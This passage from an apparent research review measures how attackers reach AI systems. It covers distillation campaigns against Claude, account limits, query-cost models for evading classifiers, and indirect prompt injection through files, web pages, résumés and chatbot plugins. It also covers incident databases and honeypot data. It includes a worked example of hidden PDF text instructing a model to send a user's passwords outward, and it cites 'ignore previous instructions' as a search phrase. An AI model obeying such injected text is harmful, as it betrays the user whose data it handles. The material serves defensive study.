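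Most published figures concern distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models, but doing this to someone else's model without permission is a form of model stealing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). In June, Anthropic told US senators about a larger campaign by Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. It lasted from 22 April to 5 June and involved 28.8 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a summary of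 a Reuters report.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five. Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million for Zhipu in 17 days, and 400,000 for Xiaomi in 20 days.

For some of these campaigns, Anthropic also gave the number of accounts. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

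| Campaign | Days | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, February report | not stated | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | – |
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Zhipu, one operation | 10 | 770,609 | 273 | 2,820 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |
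| Moonshot, one operation | 10 | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |

The number of queries per account varied widely around February's average of 670. Anthropic writes that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so it averaged at least 3,400 per account. Some accounts may also have made more queries than the table shows, because resellers of Claude access mixed these companies' requests with other customers'.

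A limit per account does not cap an attacker's total queries, because the attacker can open more accounts. If Anthropic had allowed each account only 100 exchanges over its lifetime, the three companies in the February report would have needed 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000. This would have cost them more and might have made them easier to notice. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

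A limit of 1,000 exchanges a day per account would be higher than every daily average in the table. With a limit of 100, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts on its busiest day, not many more than the roughly 25,000 that Anthropic had already linked to it in June. That limit would also block ordinary customers, since a programmer's coding agent can make hundreds of requests in a day.

### How many queries come before detection?

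Providers have published totals for campaigns they detected, but not how many queries came before detection. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to copy the reasoning of Google's Gemini model in languages other than English. Google writes that its systems recognised the attack "in real time", but it does not give the number of prompts they had answered by then or the number of accounts involved.

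A campaign can also continue after the provider has noticed it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and has not disclosed how many of the 13 million exchanges came after the detection. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. This may end a campaign more thoroughly, but the attacker can keep querying in the meantime.

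Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. At least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges are not among the 28.8 million in the June letter, even if all of the letter's exchanges took place in May or later. If those 122 million all took place between 6 June and 31 July, Alibaba averaged about 2.2 million exchanges a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period covered by the letter. Either the campaign more than tripled in speed after Anthropic's first count, or Anthropic later found earlier exchanges that this count had missed.

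Some companies obtained Claude's answers without sending queries themselves. Anthropic reports that SenseTime paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. SenseTime therefore had output access to those conversations without needing a query budget. A limit on queries would have reduced its supply only indirectly, by limiting the people whose conversations the vendors sold.

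### Labels, scores and text

Counts of queries to classifiers and to language models are hard to compare because a single query can return very different amounts of information. A content filter that returns only "allowed" or "blocked" reveals at most one bit per query, so 100,000 queries reveal at most 12.5 kilobytes. A language model can return 10,000 tokens, roughly 40 kilobytes of text, in response to one query.

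Some classifiers also return a score, which can show an attacker whether a small change to the input helped even when the label stays the same. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) say it is unclear whether any security system would return such scores, but the commercial nudity detector they tested rates each image from 1 to 5.

Providers can make each answer less useful without changing the number of queries. Google usually summarises Gemini's reasoning before showing it to users, and Anthropic now has Claude summarise its own reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model. The original form of distillation also needs the probabilities the stronger model assigns to possible outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February disclosure,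 notes that commercial services do not reveal enough information for this, so outsiders have to train on the text alone.

The Interconnects article also estimates how much text the February campaigns produced. Anthropic did not publish the length of the exchanges, so the article assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. At that length, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. For comparison, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of example answers for one stage of its training.

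Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic writes that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own research software.

### The cost of a flagged query

Researchers usually measure evasion attacks by the total number of queries, as if each one cost the same. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for systems that look for bad content, because an attacker who uploads a forbidden image and gets caught may lose the account. They propose counting these flagged queries separately:

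cost = Q_total × c_0 + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries and c_0 is the basic cost of each. Q_flagged is the number of queries the system classifies as bad, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each of those.

Evasion attacks tend to produce many flagged queries because they search for the boundary between what the system allows and what it blocks. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five existing attacks on an image classifier and counted a query as flagged if the classifier put it in the class the attacker wanted to escape. Between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged.

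They then tested the commercial nudity detector on 200 images, using an existing attack, RayS, and a version they had modified to cause fewer flagged queries. The table shows the number of queries needed for a typical image. The last two columns apply rules like Meta's, which block a user from posting for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten.

| | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts, if each is dropped after 7 violations | Accounts, if each is dropped after 10 |
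|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 | 18 |
| Modified RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 | 8 |

The modified attack makes 38% more queries but needs about half as many accounts. Under the seven-violation rule, which Debenedetti and colleagues used, it needs 12 accounts instead of 25. The ten-violation figures are an additional calculation for an attacker willing to wait out a one-day block. In both cases, the attacker gets only one image past the filter.

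Nobody lost an account in this experiment, because the company that sells the detector expects its customers to submit explicit images. Someone who pays for the detector directly can therefore query it without losing accounts, while someone who reaches the same detector by posting on a social network may lose them.

In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) object that unflagged queries use up an attacker's resources too. X, formerly Twitter, lets an account post up to 2,400 times a day. If it suspends accounts after ten violations and half of an attacker's posts are flagged, the attacker gets about 20 posts before suspension, less than 1% of the daily limit. Ten is a guess, since X's published rules mention only "repeated violations".

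An attacker who avoids flagged queries may run into the daily limit instead. Salmani and colleagues give the example of an attack with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. The flagged queries would use up ten accounts. The unflagged ones would take about 400 accounts if the attacker switched to a new account each time they reached the daily limit, or more than a year with a single account.

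Which attack is cheapest can therefore depend on costs that nobody outside the platform knows. From Facebook's and X's published rules, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. Their modified version of another attack, HopSkipJump, reduced flagged queries from 953 to about 611 but increased unflagged ones from 799 to about 1.1 million. By these figures, the modified version would be cheaper only if a flagged query cost more than about 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one. That is within the estimated range, so either version could be cheaper. Salmani and colleagues designed attacks that adapt to any cost ratio and reduced the total cost by up to 40% in some settings.

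In a distillation campaign, an attacker is unlikely to lose an account over a single query. Anthropic notes that a typical prompt can look harmless on its own, and that the pattern becomes clear only when similar prompts arrive tens of thousands of times. The attacker's main expenses are opening accounts and paying for answers.

### How reliable are the providers' figures?

Anthropic used internet addresses, details attached to requests, and infrastructure to identify the companies in its February report, sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. For example, details in some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic described its attributions as "high confidence" but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions or the counts.

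Anthropic also has reasons to emphasise the scale of the problem. It competes with the companies it accused and supports US limits on chip exports to China. In February, it argued that the campaigns "reinforce the rationale for export controls". But admitting that customers broke its rules millions of times could embarrass it.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six companies in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, which refers to "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. The Interconnects estimate for two companies alone is in the hundreds of billions of tokens, so the agencies either had a much lower estimate or were using the phrase loosely. The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, which is a mistake because Anthropic did not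 release that model until September 2025.

Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The Interconnects article, by contrast, calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. It considers the other two companies' use substantial but doubts that distillation was crucial to their models' abilities.

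China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' allegations groundless and defended distillation as a common, neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Its defense of distillation concerns whether the practice is legitimate, not how many queries the companies made. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in June. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called Anthropic's accusations an attempt to hold back competitors. Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too. Both articles appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

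Even if every attribution is correct, the counts leave out campaigns that nobody detected. The five totals in Anthropic's September report add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. Part of this increase may be because Anthropic strengthened its detection software during the year. The two reports also cover different companies and periods.

These figures come from some of the world's largest public AI services, which readily accept new customers and whose answers are unusually valuable to competitors. Attackers have far fewer ways to open thousands of accounts on a hospital's internal classifier or a bank's fraud detector. The disclosures therefore show how many queries determined companies can make to a popular commercial model, but not how many attackers can typically make to the kinds of systems in the 2023 survey.

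## How do users' files and connected apps give third parties a way in?

The companies that Anthropic accused needed accounts, or someone else's transcripts, to get Claude's answers. Someone who only wants to influence a model may need neither, because they can put text in a file, web page or email and wait for a legitimate user to give it to the model. Many people use chatbots in a way that makes this possible. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) found that 12.0% of regular users at work both shared content they had not created and connected their chatbot to other programs.

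### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat themselves.

The attack works because an application usually combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside text into one input. The model can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from text it should only process. Suppose a stranger emails a PDF to a company, and an employee asks a chatbot to summarise it. The file contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find passwords in the employee's mailbox and send them to an outside address. The employee can't see this text, but the software that extracts the file's contents passes it to the model. If the model follows the instruction and the chatbot can read and send email, the stranger gets the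 passwords.

Connected apps let the model act on injected instructions, and some also give it text written by strangers. If a chatbot reads an employee's email, anyone who knows the address can send it text, even if the employee never uploads a file.

The attacker here controls only part of one input and doesn't see the model's answer unless they can get the model to send it to them. They don't need a query budget, because the employee makes the query. For the same reason, a provider that limits or bans accounts would be restricting the employee rather than the attacker.

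Asking about third-party query access misses this route. In the 2023 practitioner survey, Grosse and colleagues asked how many outputs a third party could query. The developer of an assistant that only employees can use could truthfully choose the lowest answer, and they would count the system as closed to outside queries. But anyone who can email the employees may be able to get text into the assistant. To find this exposure, researchers have to ask who can write the text that the model reads.

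### What regular chatbot users shared and connected

Grosse, who also led the 2023 survey, and Ebert surveyed users instead of developers. In June and July 2024, they screened 3,270 UK adults through Prolific, which recruits paid survey participants. The sample was nearly representative of the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 (35.7%) used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot at least once a week, and 1,043 completed the main survey.

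The researchers then removed 137 people. Of these, 102 had failed a quality-control question, 89 had finished in less than half the median time, and 43 now said that they didn't use chatbots, with several people falling into more than one group. Among the 906 who remained, 601 used chatbots at work and 763 in their leisure time, which means that 458 did both, although the paper gives 478.

| | At work (601 people) | In leisure time (763 people) |
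|---|---|---|
| Shared content they had not created | 236 (39.3%) | 266 (34.9%) |
| Connected other programs | 142 (23.6%) | 119 (15.6%) |
| Did both | 72 (12.0%) | 63 (8.3%) |

The content was most often text, followed by documents and images at work. The programs people most often connected at work were office software, calendars and email.

The 12.0% is a share of only those regular users who used chatbots at work, so it is much higher than the share of all adults. The 72 people are 7.9% of the 906 regular users, and regular users were 35.7% of the people screened. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 2.8% of UK adults, if the people who dropped out or were removed behaved like those who stayed.

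Grosse and Ebert did not examine the content or test the chatbots, so they could not tell whether any of the content was malicious or any of the chatbots were vulnerable. "Content they had not created" includes a colleague's memo as well as a stranger's PDF. A chatbot might also ignore an injected instruction, or ask the user before sending anything.

The 72 people who did both may not have done both in the same chatbot. Nearly all participants reported using more than one, so some may have uploaded files to one and connected their calendar to another. But 38 people had connected their email at work, and some of them may not have counted incoming messages as content they shared. The share of people exposed to this combination could therefore be higher or lower than 12.0%.

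### Why multiplying the two figures gives the wrong answer

If sharing outside content and connecting programs were independent, the share of people doing both at work would be:

0.393 × 0.236 ≈ 9.3%

That is about 56 people, but 72 did both. For leisure time, the same calculation gives 5.4%, compared with the observed 8.3%.

Among the 142 people who connected programs at work, 51% also shared outside content, compared with 36% of those who had not connected any. If the two behaviours were unrelated, a difference this large would occur in fewer than 1% of samples. Perhaps people who rely more on chatbots do more of both.

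Without data on the combination, the two percentages set only wide limits. If a is the share who do one thing and b the share who do the other, then:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share who do both ≤ min(a, b)

The workplace figures are consistent with any overlap from 0% to 23.6%. Separate surveys about files and programs could not narrow this range, however many people they included, so researchers have to ask the same people about both.

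Multiplying the rates can produce a much larger error than it does here. In the 2023 practitioner survey, 39.5% of respondents let third parties query their model and 49.1% let them see its outputs. Multiplying these gives 19%, about half of the 39.0% who reported allowing both.

### Agents and website chatbots since 2024

In 2024, Grosse and Ebert asked what people uploaded and based their list of programs largely on ChatGPT's plugins. But an agent that browses the web chooses many of its inputs itself. If a user asks it to compare hotels, it may read dozens of pages the user never opened or shared, so a question about uploads would miss most of what it reads.

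The Censys count of n8n and OpenClaw servers in July 2026 showed that software connecting models to other programs is now common. But one server may have many users or none, so we can't use that count to update the 12.0% figure, which describes people in mid-2024.

Companies also connect chatbots to text that strangers write. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 plugins that add chatbots to websites. The number of sites using them rose from 10,417 in August 2024 to 17,474 in April 2025. Fifteen of the plugins can automatically collect a website's text, but they don't separate the owner's text from customers' reviews.

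To find out how often this happens, the team randomly selected 100 online shops with working chatbots, all using the most common plugin. Of these, 36 displayed reviews or comments on their product pages. The team asked those 36 chatbots about particular customers' complaints, and 13 gave details from the reviews. So 13% of the shops had a chatbot that read customers' text, though the true share could be between about 7% and 21%. Some chatbots refused to discuss customers, so the test may have missed others that read reviews. The 13% measures exposure rather than attacks, because the team posted no reviews of its own.

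The plugins can also give a stranger's text too much authority. Model providers label each message with a role, and they train models to give the most weight to the "system" role, which is meant for the developer's instructions. Text from outside sources belongs in the "tool" role, which gets the least weight. Only one of the 15 plugins used the tool role for text from the website, while seven used the system role. Those seven were on about three-quarters of the sites in April 2025. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, injected prompts made the chatbot perform unauthorised tasks in 25% to 100% of cases when plugins broke these role boundaries, and in 0% to 25% when they didn't.

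### Hidden text in résumés and manuscripts

Many employers screen résumés with software, which gives job applicants a reason to try an injection. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ, dated between 2019 and 2025. Their detector looked for text that a person could not see, such as tiny text or text that matched the background. A language model then judged whether the applicant had hidden it to manipulate the screening. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.0%.

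More than 90% of these résumés contained hidden skills, experience or other keywords, with no instruction to the model. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before language models were common in recruitment. The percentages for the study's two datasets imply that about 140 résumés, or 0.07% of the total, contained explicit instructions, such as a demand for a top rating.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% estimate a conservative lower bound, but their own checks don't support this. About 14% of the flagged résumés covered by these checks were false alarms, which would lower the rate to 0.9%. They also found no hidden text in 100 résumés that had passed two detectors, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of up to about 3% among the others that passed. The true rate could therefore be slightly below 1% or several times higher.

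Some researchers have hidden instructions in their manuscripts to influence reviewers who use chatbots. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such manuscripts. Most of the instructions were to give a positive review or recommend accepting the paper. The reviewer is the legitimate user, and the author needs no access to the reviewer's chatbot.

### Counts of hidden instructions on the web

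Agents that browse can encounter instructions on any page. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions". They then removed tutorials and news articles about the attack, mostly by grouping similar matches and inspecting examples. This left 43% of the matches.

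*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) covers only headers, the technical information that a web server sends with a page. Signals Corps, the company which did the study, also checked llms.txt files, where website owners can leave information for language models. The rates in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Search | Sample | Injections found | Rate per million |
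|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues, pages | 1.2 billion pages | 9,676 pages | 8 |
| Khodayari and colleagues, hosts | 24.8 million hosts | 285 hosts | 11 |
| Andrews, headers | 217 million responses | 30 attempts | 0.14 |
| Signals Corps, llms.txt files | 113,457 sites | 2 sites | 18 |

These rates depend heavily on what researchers count. Khodayari and colleagues found 5,408 injections in headers set by website operators, or 4.5 per million pages, more than 30 times Andrews' rate. They counted an injection again on every page that carried it, so a single website could add hundreds. They also counted every matching header as an injection without further checks. Andrews found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, but classed only 30 cases as attempted injections.

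Website operators were responsible for 81% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that other people publish on a platform, such as job postings, and appeared on 2,058 pages across 25 hosts. The remaining 1.8% were in comments and other user posts, on 127 pages. A website's operator is also a third party to someone whose agent visits the page, but about a fifth of the injections came from people who could add text to websites they didn't run.

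Many of the instructions were also meant to keep AI systems away. The team added examples from Censys and Shodan, for a total of 15,387, and labeled each injection by purpose, sometimes with more than one label. More than half were meant to disrupt the model, usually by making it produce nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, about 3,100 to expose automated visitors, and only 13 to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions.

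Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections, using typical phrases, its Gemini model and a final human review. It found mostly pranks, advertising and attempts to deter AI agents, but the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could represent a handful of pages or thousands. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

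These searches can miss instructions in images, in other languages or in unfamiliar wording. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and a website could show an injection only to visitors it recognises as AI agents, so the rate of 8 per million pages is probably too low. The rate also weights every page equally, whereas an attacker would choose pages that agents are likely to visit.

Khodayari and colleagues found that most models ignored the injections. They asked 13 models to summarize 100 web pages, each in four formats, and the models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% when the page was reduced to plain text, which removes clues that an instruction was hidden, and 8% for small models reading plain text. None of the models could use tools, so the test did not measure how often an agent would go on to send an email or make a payment.

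## Which kinds of access do recorded attacks use?

Researchers study practitioners' reports, incident databases and decoy servers to find out which of these kinds of access attackers have used. Few of the records are detailed enough to show this, but in those that are, attackers mostly relied on access that any user has, such as the ability to choose an input, or on access they took from an employee. In one survey of 139 practitioners, 24 said that someone had got around an AI system they worked with, but only three of those 24 described what seems to have been a deliberate attack on a model.

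### What practitioners had seen

Several members of the team behind the 2023 survey had already run a smaller one. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, although a later passage in the paper gives 16%. Eight of the 24 had experienced more than four circumventions.

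The researchers also asked for a short description, which shows how little the 17.3% has to do with attacks on models.

| What the 24 people described | People | Share of all 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a model, apparently deliberate | 3 | 2.2% |
| Image recognition errors in self-driving cars, perhaps accidental | 2 | 1.4% |
| Data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| Other intrusion, such as hackers mining cryptocurrency | 4 | 2.9% |
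| No description, or too vague to classify | 9 | 6.5% |

Grosse and colleagues count the first two rows together as five attacks on machine learning (3.6%), but the people who reported the car errors doubted that they were deliberate. Of the other three, one was evasion and two were poisoning. In the evasion case, job seekers spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked, which required only the ability to submit inputs. In one poisoning case, a partner company's employees, who were labelling training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. The respondent who reported the other poisoning case wrote only that systems had been "retrained to provide false outputs".

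The 2023 survey could easily have missed the labelling case, because a company that considers its partners covered by its access controls would not be among the 6.6% counted as open to poisoning.

The number of real attacks is also uncertain. If all the vague replies, data breaches and car errors were attacks on models, the total would rise from three people to 20, or 14% of the sample. The researchers add that they may have underestimated attacks because 35 respondents were academics without industry experience. Respondents could also report only what they had noticed and thought of as an attack. One had seen users try different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, and then share the results. This is evasion through queries, but the respondent mentioned it when asked about membership inference.

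### Cheap tricks against a phishing detector

Apruzzese and colleagues argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers usually get past machine-learning systems with simple methods. In one of their case studies, the makers of phishing pages evaded a commercial detector with easy tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, which require no knowledge of the model.

Phishers have little reason to compute the best way to blur a logo if they can blur it by hand and see whether the page stays online. They control the whole page, and victims will accept a slightly fuzzy logo. Some phishers could still have computed the blur, since a finished page does not show how it was made. Keeping the model's weights secret does little to stop phishers who work by hand. The people who held masks and printed photographs up to ID.me's cameras didn't need the weights either.

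This evidence over-represents crude attacks because it includes only pages that someone eventually recognised as phishing. An attack subtle enough to fool both the detector and the people checking its results would not be in the sample.

### What incident databases count

Members of the same survey team later worked with people from industry, government and non-profits on a standard way to report attacks. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) also compares nine existing collections of AI incidents and gives their sizes as of July 2026.

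| Collection | Entries | What it covers | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | over 16,600 | All kinds of incident | Media, research papers |
| Huntr | over 2,300 | Software security | Users' submissions |
| AI Risk Database | over 2,000 | AI security | Users' submissions |
| AI Vulnerability Database | over 1,500 | All kinds of incident | Media, research papers |
| AI Incident Database | over 1,500 | All kinds of incident | Media, research papers |
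| Deepfake database | 200 | Offensive uses of AI | Media |
| LVE | 136 | All kinds of incident | Media, research papers, submissions |
| Grosse and colleagues' collection | 32 | Ethical and security incidents | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE case studies | 31 | All kinds of incident | Media, research papers |

None of these totals is a count of attacks on AI systems. "All kinds" includes ethical failures with no attacker, such as a biased hiring tool, and uses of AI to attack other targets. A collection that draws on research papers may include demonstrations as well as real attacks. The same event can appear in several collections, so adding the totals would count some events more than once.

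Six of the nine collections rely at least partly on media reports. Journalists are more likely to hear about a public chatbot that insults customers than about a fraud detector that someone has quietly learned to evade. The second-smallest collection, with 32 entries, is the only one made up of anonymous reports. Companies may prefer to report anonymously when an incident would embarrass them. Bieringer and colleagues expect more first-hand reports as laws such as the EU's AI Act make reporting mandatory.

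Even a complete database would depend on its definition of an incident. Bieringer and colleagues propose two conditions:

AI security incident = (confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system affected) and (harm results)

Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights (including intellectual property rights), and damage to property, communities or the environment. A stranger's use of an open Ollama server is not an incident under this definition unless it causes one of these harms. The definition also doesn't mention an attacker, although elsewhere the paper distinguishes security incidents from ethical ones by whether there is an attacker. Read literally, the definition would include a power cut that shuts down a hospital's diagnostic system and injures a patient.

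Their reporting scheme could make it easier to count the kinds of access attackers use. It has separate forms for vulnerabilities and incidents, because one flaw can lead to many incidents and one incident can involve several flaws. The forms record which model was involved, its purpose, which part of the system the attacker targeted and where in the supply chain the flaw arose. The European standards body ETSI has adopted the scheme as the basis for a reporting standard. In the team's tests, people who classified the same incidents identified similar topics, but a language model such as ChatGPT was of limited use for classifying them.

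### OWASP's vote and its incident records

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. Earlier editions were based only on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) compared that judgement with records of real incidents.

According to the security company ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 records and built classifiers to sort them by risk. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail. The project gave the records about a quarter of the weight and the practitioners' vote about three-quarters, so that one unusual year of data could not overturn the vote.

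Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, and it came first in the final list. It ranked twelfth in the incident records, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), a blog post by someone who worked on the comparison. The post reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 between the vote and the records, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two may agree moderately or no better than chance.

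The vote may rest on few people. ReversingLabs mentions hundreds of practitioners, whereas RockCyber says about 29 people took the survey. Both could be right if hundreds contributed to the document but only 29 filled in the survey. In that case, each voter would account for about 3.4% of the vote, and replacing a few of them could have changed the order.

It is also unclear how the weights produced the final order. A weighted average of the two ranks would give prompt injection:

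0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75

Sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly in the vote and the records, and finished second overall. If it was second in both, its average rank would be 2, ahead of prompt injection, so OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks or adjusted the result afterwards. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) suggests an adjustment, since it describes OWASP's explanation for the missing incidents as the main reason prompt injection kept first place.

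A larger problem is that many of the "incidents" may not be attacks. RockCyber lists CVE, GitHub Security Advisories, OSV and AIAAIC as its sources. The first three catalogue software flaws, which can be listed before anyone has exploited them, so an entry is evidence that a system was exposed but not that an attacker used the access. Only AIAAIC is a database of harms, and many of those involve no attacker. Misinformation, for example, came near the top in the records and near the bottom in the vote, the widest gap on the list, but a model can misinform people without an attacker. Prompt injection's twelfth place therefore doesn't show how often attackers use it compared with other attacks.

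### Why does prompt injection have so few records?

OWASP attributes the low count to good defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Alternatively, practitioners may overrate the risk, and few attackers may attempt prompt injection. A third explanation, from RockCyber, is that the databases are a poor fit for prompt injection. A CVE entry describes a flaw in a particular version of a product, but prompt injection often has no specific affected version, no patch, and no vendor who accepts that there is a flaw.

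These explanations concern different parts of one calculation:

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes recorded

OWASP's explanation is that few attempts succeed, and RockCyber's is that few successes get recorded. If practitioners overrate the risk, there may simply be few serious attempts. The total number of records doesn't show which explanation is right. Ten records could come from 10,000 attempts if 1% succeed and a tenth of those successes are recorded, or from 40 attempts if half succeed and half of those successes are recorded.

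Companies that filter the text going into their models could start by publishing how many injections they block and what the attackers wanted. If OWASP is right, these companies should be blocking large numbers of malicious injections, and comparable companies with weaker defences should suffer many more successful ones. If practitioners overrate the risk, even poorly defended systems should receive few malicious injections. To test RockCyber's explanation, researchers could check what share of the successful injections that companies confirmed internally reached a public database. They would need to compare that share with the share for another kind of attack, because companies may keep all kinds of incidents quiet.

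Some evidence from the open web favours the view that serious attempts are rare. Of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, only 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions. But their tests also partly support OWASP's explanation, since most models ignored injections even without an extra filter. Neither result covers injections emailed to a chosen company, which would probably be more dangerous than those left on public pages.

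OWASP's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the view of Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. ReversingLabs reports both this view and OWASP's advice to assume that attackers will eventually fool the model and to limit what it can reach. OWASP's explanation and Wilson's view are compatible only if such limits are already common, because an injection that fools a model but can't reach anything valuable would cause little damage and might never be recorded in a database.

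### Attacks that look like ordinary errors

Victims may also record an injection as another kind of problem. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case involving GPT-Researcher, an AI agent that searches the web and a document collection and writes a report. A user complained that one report contained incorrect information, while reports on other tasks were fine. The analyst considered whether the model had made something up, someone had manipulated a web page, or someone had planted false information in the document collection.

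The agent's log listed its research plan, the pages it had visited and its requests to the language model. This was enough to rule out the first two causes, but not to find where the false information had entered the program. The analyst found 1,895 places in the code where outside content could have come in. The log helped reduce these to 1,518, which would have taken hours to check by hand. The false information had entered through a single line that loads a document, and the log had no entry for it.

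Without this work, the case would probably have been recorded as a model's mistake. In OWASP's scheme, an attack through a poisoned document could then be counted as misinformation, making misinformation look more common than it is and the attack's correct category look rarer. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that groups an agent application's code by the kind of source it reads from, such as web pages or stored documents, so that an analyst can search one group at a time. It narrowed the search to the correct entry point in all eight incidents tested, across five applications. Because these incidents were test cases for the tool rather than a sample of attacks in general, they can't show which entry points attackers use most. The study also excludes agents like OpenClaw, in which the model itself decides what to do next.

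Poisoning a document collection may require no unusual access to the AI system. Cai and colleagues note that an attacker can change a stored document directly, outside the agent. The agent's log then records only when the agent later reads the document. To find out how the attacker got in, an investigator would need the records of the system that stores the files, and the attack might look like any other break-in.

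### What decoy servers record

Honeypots avoid some of these problems because their owners design them to keep detailed logs. They also have no legitimate users, so every request comes from someone who went looking for a server.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning and attacks, recorded about 91,000 sessions on decoy Ollama servers from October 2025 to January 2026. About 80,000 of these (88%) came from two IP addresses over eleven days, starting on 28 December. The senders tried the names of more than 70 models and asked harmless test questions, apparently to find servers that forward requests to paid commercial models. In a separate campaign, people tried to make the decoys contact outside addresses. GreyNoise thought they were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

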